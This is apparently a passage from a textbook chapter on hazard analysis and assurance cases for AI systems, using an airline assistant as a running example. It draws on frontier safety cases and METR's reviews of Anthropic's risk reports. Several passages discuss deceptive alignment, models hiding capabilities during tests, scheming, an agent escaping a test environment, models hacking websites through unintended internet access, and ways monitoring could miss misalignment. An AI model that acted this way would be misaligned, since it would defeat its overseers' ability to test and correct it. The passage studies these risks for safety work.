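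A component's place in the control structure could change. The sepsis alert is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but the alert system controls them if the hospital obliges them to act on it. Identifying unsafe control actions needed the least change, though whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on technical timing. Rismani and colleagues added a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do and its safeguards no longer match.

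The system boundary was hardest to set in the generative case. The insulin system has an obvious controller during operation and one action to examine, the dose. An image platform has no similar limit on its uses, and "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. The analysts therefore narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard, where someone can prevent a false or harmful image from spreading by changing the prompt, applying a filter or deciding not to publish.

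### Code models

Hazard analysis of language models began with models that write programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, included a short analysis that drew on Leveson's work. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described the full method.

Researchers assessing the hazards of Codex evaluated its capabilities first, because an ordinary risk assessment assumes that engineers already know what a system can do and how it fails, and nobody knew this about Codex. It could handle two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it could not produce correct concurrent code, in which several processes run at once.

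They then rated each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The hazard that Codex would complete buggy code with more bugs received 2B, which meant "stop operations and rectify immediately". They expected security tools and targeted training to lower it to 2C, a rating that left senior managers to accept or reject the risk. The hazard that Codex would help someone build a weapons system received 1E, because the model could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code.

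The second rating, "improbable", was based on a limitation that no longer holds, because public models can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day. Khlaaf and colleagues foresaw this change and listed continuous evaluation of capabilities as the check on that hazard. Aircraft parts, by contrast, rarely gain new capabilities between one analysis and the next.

### Agents and a warehouse robot

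*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to models that act through tools. Its example is a calendar assistant with three tools, for listing events, changing events and sending email. A user adds an appointment to be treated for a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues that the treatment is the reason.

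Finding such hazards in advance starts with identifying what each affected person values and defining losses in terms of those values. The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice, so the agent must not reveal private details in emails without the user's permission, and it must email every attendee after each change. Software outside the model enforces both requirements whenever the agent calls a tool.

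Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of this arrangement with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but none with them. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The guarantee depends on private data being labeled correctly, and the team has not yet built the enforcement software for a real agent.

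The method looks much easier to apply to a machine with a limited set of actions. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) analyses an Amazon warehouse robot that uses a neural network to recognise people and objects. Its controllers have only a few actions, such as stop, resume, slow down and reroute. The analysis identifies nine unsafe control actions, and in several of the scenarios that lead to them, every part works as designed. In one, a warehouse runs 50 robots in a zone designed for 20, so response time rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds and a robot stops too late. In another, workers wear yellow vests that did not appear in the training images.

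Charnetzki (2025) prepared reusable hazard scenarios for language models with retrieval, a closer match to the airline's service. They include unacceptable replies to harmless requests, bad output that nobody detects, and users who trust the system too much or too little. A team can start from this list, though it still has to decide which replies are unacceptable for its own customers.

### FMEA needs parts that fail separately

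Khlaaf's general objection to FMEA is that engineers lack failure data for the parts of a neural network. This doesn't rule out using FMEA for the rest of the assistant's service configuration. For example, "Retrieval cuts off the refund page" is a good FMEA row because the failure has a definite cause and a test would detect it.

The weights don't divide into parts with their own failure modes. In the editing experiments described earlier, Anand could not attribute the damage to any one of five altered layers. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues treated the whole image model as one component with the function "generate 16 images per prompt", and they acknowledge that its architecture is hard to break into parts. An FMEA can list bad outputs for such a component, but the cause given in the airline's row, "model departs from the page", hardly explains more than the failure mode does.

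Occurrence is also hard to score. The score of 7 came from a failure rate of 2% on one message. If messages about illness make up 1% of traffic and nothing else triggers the failure, it affects 0.02% of conversations, and the score should be lower. In an extreme case, the sample entry in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats a model's alignment training as the component and "Deceptive alignment occurs" as the failure mode, meaning that the model only appears to share its developers' aims. The entry rates severity as catastrophic, detection as extremely unlikely, and occurrence as "Low but non-zero". If severity and detection each score 10, the risk priority number is 100 with an occurrence score of 1 and 300 with a score of 3, and nobody has data that would favour either score.

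One response is to broaden the definition of a part. Pan and colleagues propose an FMEA on four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's behaviour, and the network of agents and people around it. This covers failures that an ordinary parts list would miss. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no component appears to have failed in isolation.

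But the levels overlap. Pan and colleagues place a single incident, in which an agent escapes from a test environment, on all four. This helps analysts find several remedies, but an analyst who gives each level its own row and risk number will count one event four times. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so analysts can't simply multiply the failure rates of separate rows.

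Vinay's fifteen failure modes could save analysts some of the work of listing their own. Analysts could also collect failure modes from public incident reports, but *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that these reports appear only after something has gone wrong and that outsiders can't examine the components involved. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose not to use FMEA for a coding agent inside an AI company because they expected the main risks to come from interactions between parts.

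### What STPA needs from a controller

STPA doesn't need separable parts, but it does need to know who controls what. The PHASE guideline asks for four things about each controller, and the warehouse robot supplies them much more readily than a general-purpose chat model does:

| | Warehouse robot | General-purpose chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and constraints | move stock, and keep farther from people than the braking distance | whatever operators and users ask, within a behaviour document |
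| Available actions | stop, resume, slow down, reroute | any text, and any tool that someone connects |
| Information | laser scanner and cameras | the text in its context |
| Process model | an explicit map and a list of detected objects | nothing that an analyst can read directly |

The process model matters most in the fourth step of STPA, because many loss scenarios involve a controller whose process model is wrong. Negri can require that the robot's estimate of its position stay within 0.2 metres of the truth, and engineers can measure whether it does. An analyst can write that the airline's assistant "believes illness is an exception", but this may only restate that the assistant made a false promise.

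In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that STPA can be applied to AI even though nobody can read an AI system's process model directly, because STPA has long covered organisations, and nobody can read a person's process model either. They concede that AI differs from people in speed and in how far deception could spread. Another difference is that an investigator can interview a pilot and compare the answers with the pilot's training and experience, whereas a language model's account of its own reasoning is often wrong.

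Their own analysis avoids this problem differently, by treating the AI as the controlled process and a human as the controller. The analyst then needs to know what the human believes about the AI rather than how the AI represents the world. The human may believe, for instance, that the AI shares the designer's goals when it doesn't. This approach suits the airline, whose managers may believe that the assistant always follows the refund page. It works less well once the assistant makes decisions that nobody reviews.

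The set of actions is easier to define for an agent than for a conversation. Doshi and colleagues can examine three tools, and the airline can similarly block a "pay refund" tool unless the booking system confirms the claim. But the false promise causes harm through text alone, without any tool call. Treating "promise a refund" as a control action requires some program or person to decide whether "we can look into returning your fare" is a promise, which is the oracle problem again.

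STPA also deliberately leaves out likelihood, so a filter that misses one false promise in ten has the same entry in the table of unsafe control actions as a filter that misses one in a million. For a sampling model, engineers also need failure rates to decide which entries to work on.

Harms spread across many outputs pose a different problem for STPA. The PHASE analysis of storyboards, for example, lists "loss of diversity" among its losses. Suppose an image model draws nearly every pilot as a man. Each picture may be acceptable on its own, and no single use of the "generate" command is unsafe. The hazard lies in the images as a whole, so the analyst has to look for a control action that affects all of them, such as selecting the training data or approving a release.

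### Restricting the analysis to one deployment

Most of these difficulties are smaller when analysts study one service. Doshi and colleagues confine their approach to task-specific agents, arguing that nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent of very wide scope. The storyboard boundary in PHASE serves the same purpose. The airline needs a list of what the assistant can do to passengers, which is short enough for a team to examine, rather than a list of everything its supplier's model could do.

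The restriction has drawbacks, however. A supplier with thousands of business customers can't analyse every use, and those customers can't see how the model was trained. A flaw that causes a few false promises at each of 1,000 companies may look minor in each company's analysis. A new version of the model can also invalidate the assumptions behind all these analyses on the same day, which is the kind of loss scenario that PHASE added.

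Analysts outside a company also soon run out of information. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI developers' published safety frameworks and found a named controller with authority to widen a model's deployment, but none with authority to narrow it. They note that someone inside the companies may have that authority. The airline would have the same problem with its supplier, but it could at least ask who can withdraw a bad update.

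### Do these methods find hazards that others miss?

In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) claims that methods based on systems thinking, such as STPA, are more inclusive than traditional analysis and "orders of magnitude less expensive". In the text-to-image study, one STPA took about as long as one FMEA, though the exercise was small and the analysts were not specialists. Barrett and colleagues point to STPA's record of finding hazards in conventional systems that other methods missed, but say that no technique can guarantee a complete list.

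For learned systems, the evidence is mostly examples. The text-to-image study shows that FMEA and STPA can produce different lists and that both can find problems its authors had not seen discussed. The PHASE team argues that an audit of the sepsis model alone could report good accuracy and miss the doctor who misreads its alerts. That is plausible, but they didn't commission such an audit for comparison. Negri judges two of the nine unsafe actions hard to capture with FMEA, but doesn't report an FMEA of the same robot. One of the two is a confident wrong classification of an unfamiliar object, yet it seems "perception reports the wrong object" could be a row in an FMEA worksheet.

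Even so, practical interest in STPA is growing. At a March 2026 workshop, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, from MIT and Google) had participants apply the method to software outages. This is evidence that engineers find STPA worth learning, which is weaker than evidence that it prevents losses.

Analysts also differ. Carlucci and colleagues expect other people with the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards, and the PHASE team recommends having several analysts and comparing their lists. The overlap between two lists can also give a rough idea of how much both teams missed. If one team finds $n_1$ hazards, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, an estimate of the total is

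$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the airline's teams find 20 and 25 hazards, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50, and the teams have found 35 between them, so about 15 remain. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. But obscure hazards are hard for every team to find, much as several programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made mistakes on the same geometry, so more than 15 probably remain.

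Language models complicate this check, because analysts now use them to fill in the lists. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) finds them effective at working systematically through a checklist of ways a control action can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in it, such as emailing a report while validation errors remain unresolved. If both of the airline's teams used the same model and 20 of their hazards matched, the formula would estimate a total of 25, which suggests none were missing, although the teams would have found ten fewer hazards than before.

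## Assurance cases: can an argument replace a proof of correctness?

The airline's list of dangers from hazard analysis is probably incomplete, and someone still has to decide whether the assistant may go live. For the refund program, a proof could settle much of that decision. Once a programmer has corrected the sign, there are only two cases to check. The program returns the full price up to and including 24 hours and nothing after that, as the written rule requires. Nobody can prove anything similar about the assistant, because no rule defines the right reply to every message and nobody can reason from billions of weights to what the model will write.

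An assurance case supports a weaker conclusion than a proof of correctness. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a British defence definition of the safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Even a proof needs an argument of this kind to supplement it, because proving the refund program correct doesn't show that the booking system sends it the right number of hours.

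### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, record or observation. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim.

People tend to leave out the argument because it seems obvious, but it often isn't. The 149 clean runs from the earlier test of a repaired prompt are about 18 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.1% as if it is 2%, but less than twice as likely at 0.1% as at 0.5%. They are therefore good evidence that the rate has fallen below 2%, but poor evidence that it has fallen below 0.5%.

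A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in an argument. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that rebut a claim from defeaters that undercut its support. A week of complaints about invented refunds would rebut the claim that the repair worked. If the tester had used the same random seed for all 149 runs, that would undercut the evidence, although the repair might still have worked.

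Suppose the airline wants to claim that customers receive a refund promise it won't honour in at most one conversation in 1,000. A false promise reaches a customer only if the assistant writes it and the filter passes it. If the assistant writes one in at most 1% of conversations and the filter misses at most 10% of these promises, the limit holds, because 1% × 10% = 0.1%.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
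|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a false promise in at most 1% of conversations | 4 found in 1,000 conversations sampled from real traffic | the clerks who read them may have overlooked some |
| The filter misses at most 10% of false promises (weakest step) | it caught 97 of 100 that engineers wrote | the assistant may word its own differently |
| Both figures will hold until the next review | the supplier has agreed to announce new versions | customers may start asking about other things |

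The samples are large enough for the first two claims. With 95% confidence, the first supports an upper bound of about 0.9% and the second an upper bound of about 7.6%. But the assistant didn't write the promises in the second sample, so the only directly relevant evidence about the filter is how it handles the four false promises that the assistant did write. If it caught two of them, the best estimate of what reaches customers would be 0.4% × 50% = 0.2%, twice the permitted limit. The engineers would need to collect many more of the assistant's own false promises before they could rely on this step at all.

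### AMLAS and the narrow component

In 2021 Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It is a method for building a safety case for one learned component, such as a car's pedestrian detector, in six stages:

1. Take the safety requirements that the system's engineers have assigned to the component, and describe where it will operate.
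2. Translate them into requirements that a test can measure, on both accuracy and robustness.
3. Show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements inside the whole system, and monitor whether the earlier assumptions hold in use.

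Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and the team returns to an earlier stage when it finds a problem.

AMLAS begins after a hazard analysis of the whole system, so the component must already have a definite job. It is meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. It also requires developers to control the data and describe in advance what the component will encounter. The airline's assistant meets few of these conditions. The airline never saw the training data, customers can type anything, and the supplier didn't train the model for any particular airline.

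The filter fits much better. Its job is to decide whether a draft reply promises money. The airline can require it to flag at least 99% of such drafts in six languages, collect and label real drafts from the assistant, and withhold some from the developers for the final test. That would also fix the weakest step in the table.

### Trusting the guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, turn this preference for the simpler part into a general strategy. They reserve "assurance" for justified confidence that harmful behaviour will be absent or very rare, for instance at most once in a million demands. As the chapter on reliability showed, testing alone can't establish rates that low, so engineers of critical systems also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that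 understanding out of reach for learned components, whose behaviour is developed by experiment on a limited set of examples.

They conclude that the main strategy for such systems cannot be fault avoidance and must instead be fault tolerance, with simpler guards that monitor the learned component while it runs. A guard may use some machine learning if a still simpler guard monitors it, but the series should end in conventional software that engineers can verify. They contrast this "dependability perspective" with a "trustworthiness perspective", in which developers seek assurance for the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning and internal guardrails. In practice they expect a spectrum between the two, depending on how much the assurance case relies on the model.

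The airline can put numbers on that credit. Suppose it wants at most one false promise per million conversations. If it gives the model no credit, it must assume a false promise in every conversation, so the guard may miss only one in a million. If it credits the model with making a false promise in at most 2% of conversations, the guard may miss one in 20,000. The second miss rate is far easier to test, but the case no longer holds if a new version of the model exceeds 2%.

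The main difficulty is that many guards must perceive the same world as the model. A self-driving car's guard can calculate a braking distance with textbook physics, but it needs machine learning to find the car in front. Similarly, the airline's guard must recognise a promise however the assistant words it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing less trust in such perception, for example by using diverse systems or by dividing the operating conditions into very small domains.

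Guards also need a clear definition of what to stop. The refund rule provides one, but no simple program can tell whether advice to a stranded passenger is sound. For general-purpose models, the two authors therefore give a larger role to resilience, which means accepting some failures and recovering from them. They acknowledge that this does not directly apply where a failure would be irreversible.

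### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, took up safety cases in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that a developer define the outcomes it must prevent, break the deployed system into parts, and argue that neither the parts nor their interactions will cause those outcomes. They sorted the arguments into four types: the model is unable to do the harm, outside controls would prevent the harm, the model can be trusted not to do it, or credible AI advisers judge the system safe. Marie Buhl and colleagues described how companies and governments could use safety cases to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy in a particular way.

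The inability argument is the easiest to test. A template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, also from 2024, applies it to cyberattacks. Its top claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two others: the model would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer describes how an attacker might use the model, derives test tasks from those descriptions, and shows that the model cannot do them well enough to matter.

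In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how sure anyone could be of a safety case's conclusion. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, which requires each step's smaller claims, if true, to guarantee the larger one. Its users weigh each piece of evidence by how well it separates the claim from its alternatives, and they search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. They then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or record the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable. Assigning a probability to the case is worthwhile only if its logic is sound.

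Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. Two methods gave this figure. One adds up the doubts, so each component may contribute 5%/7, or about 0.7%. The other multiplies the confidences and assumes that they are independent:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

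Confidence falls quickly as a case grows.

| Confidence in each component | All 7 hold | All 50 hold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 93% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% |

The table assumes that the components are independent. Adding the doubts gives a lower limit that holds however the components are related, and the true figure may be higher if they tend to hold or fail together. Barrett and colleagues also note that a different structure might help, such as several separate arguments for the same claim.

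Remaining doubt can matter more than the claim itself. Suppose the airline is 95% confident that at most 0.1% of conversations contain a false promise. In the worst case, every conversation contains one if the claim is wrong, so the probability for a random conversation could be as high as

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 5.1\%$$

The worst case is too pessimistic for refunds, because the airline would soon notice an assistant that bad. It matters more when a single failure would be catastrophic and nobody would get the chance to notice a pattern. Halving the doubt about the claim would nearly halve the worst-case figure, while strengthening the claim from 0.1% to 0.01% would hardly change it.

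To estimate the percentages for individual components, Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi exercise, which normally collects and refines experts' estimates, but used language models instead of experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily right, because models often make the same errors. The team found credible numbers hard to obtain, though trying to produce them exposed weaknesses that a developer could fix.

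### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli from the AMLAS team, want safety cases for frontier models but argue that AI researchers use the term without adopting much of the method. They mainly object that these cases start too late. A traditional safety case is developed alongside the system, from the first design to decommissioning. Frontier safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release, and the argument that it is safe rests on a failure to find problems. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of that development.

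Clymer and colleagues wrote about deployment decisions and said that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about further training. A more substantial reply is that engine designers know what their decisions achieve, while a developer who makes a careful choice, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data, still has to test the model to learn what it changed. Development records therefore can't show what a model's design decisions achieved, as they can for an engine, but they can still suggest what to test. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. An assurance case that began with the decision to reward thumbs-up ratings would have given someone a reason to write one.

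Feakins and colleagues object that the choice of hazards is narrow and inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, which they define by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who decides. Sycophancy that damages people's mental health could fall outside such a case. A developer can reasonably limit a case to catastrophes if it says so plainly, but the airline then has to remember that its supplier's case does not cover refunds.

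They also found a gap in the cyber template, which links evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks without an argument. If that evidence were a set of failed attempts, for example, the missing argument would have to show that the testers had got the best performance out of the model and that the tasks resembled what real attackers want. This is a fair criticism of one diagram, but a developer can fix it by adding the argument. The complaint about starting late is harder to answer, because nobody can properly document earlier decisions after training.

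In their sample case, Feakins and colleagues cover deceptive alignment and AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with separate arguments for development, deployment and the period after deployment. Their evidence comes from published research rather than one real model, so the sample illustrates a form of argument but does not show that any system is safe.

### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

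According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different objection. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People asked to show that a system is safe, rather than to find out how dangerous it is, have a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop once they have enough.

The York team replies that a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what safety engineers already condemn as "paper safety". But experienced industries produce paper safety too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was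 already safe because it had flown for decades, and had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

Assurance 2.0 partly remedies this by making the search for defeaters part of the assurance work. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the search to people outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. This works only if they can see the evidence and their objections can get the company's argument rejected.

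Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She therefore thinks outside investigators should produce and publish new evidence instead of checking a structured case. Her objection concerns the current state of the science. Writing out an assurance case step by step can reveal which evidence is missing, although it can't supply that evidence.

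### A case under review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long argument about misalignment that has most of the features of a safety case. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The argument separates known misalignment from two unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The total risk is then

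$$R=\sum_k P_k\,H_k\,U_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ occurs, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on the estimates. The main claims express these in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

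Many of those estimates depend on the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue a hidden aim without revealing it in their written reasoning or actions. This is an inability argument, and its evidence is that the models do badly on tests of such skills. One defeater is that a model able to hide its abilities might do so during the tests. Anthropic lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes among the report's limitations.

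The claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely rests on four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, examination of the actual training, and assessment of the finished models. If each line wrongly reassured Anthropic about one badly misaligned model in five, and their failures were independent, all four would fail together for only 0.16% of such models. But if a shared weakness made all four fail for 5% of such models, the joint failure rate would be at least 5%.

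The terms of the sum need the same care, because $U_k$ must describe the cases that got past the earlier checks. Mowshowitz disputes the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Such misalignment would already have escaped detection, so monitoring is less likely to catch it than a test on known problems would suggest. He also reports that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which weakens the assumption that it would notice trouble.

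METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

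Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the claims, but they did not independently test the models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR therefore accepted the top claim while rejecting much of the argument for it, and other reviews have ended similarly. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it also accepted the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. In November, when it had much more access to private data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks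 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

How long a safety conclusion holds may depend on why it is true. Confidence that a model is too weak to do serious harm has to be re-established whenever the model improves, while confidence based on good safeguards could carry over to a stronger model that keeps them.

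### Updates and unknown generalisation

METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report covers. METR estimates that the length of software tasks models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so it would grow by about 85% in that time.

One response is to state in advance which changes would leave a case valid. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models deployed in summer 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such a scope is useful only if its limits correspond to whatever makes the model safe, and researchers don't know enough about generalisation to set those limits with confidence.

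In ordinary software, engineers work out which parts of a program a change can affect and reuse the rest of the assurance case. Correcting the sign in the refund program doesn't require them to revisit the argument about how another program converts currencies. Engineers can't work out the effects of retraining in this way, as the earlier experiments with insecure code and edited weights showed, so they cannot assume that any previous test result still holds for the new weights.

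Unknown generalisation weakens a case even when nothing changes, because the step from tests to use assumes that the model behaves the same way in both. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to cut scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. However, the researchers warned that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. More tests of the same kind would narrow the statistical uncertainty but would not address this defeater. Anthropic's report lists the same problem among its limitations.

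The airline could reduce its dependence on these assumptions by taking refund decisions away from the assistant and having the corrected refund program display them in a separate box that the model cannot write to. The argument for that box would still hold if the model were replaced, because it does not rely on the model's behaviour. The assistant could still write a courteous sentence that a customer takes for a promise, so the airline would also need the filter, and would have to retest it on each new model's drafts before release.
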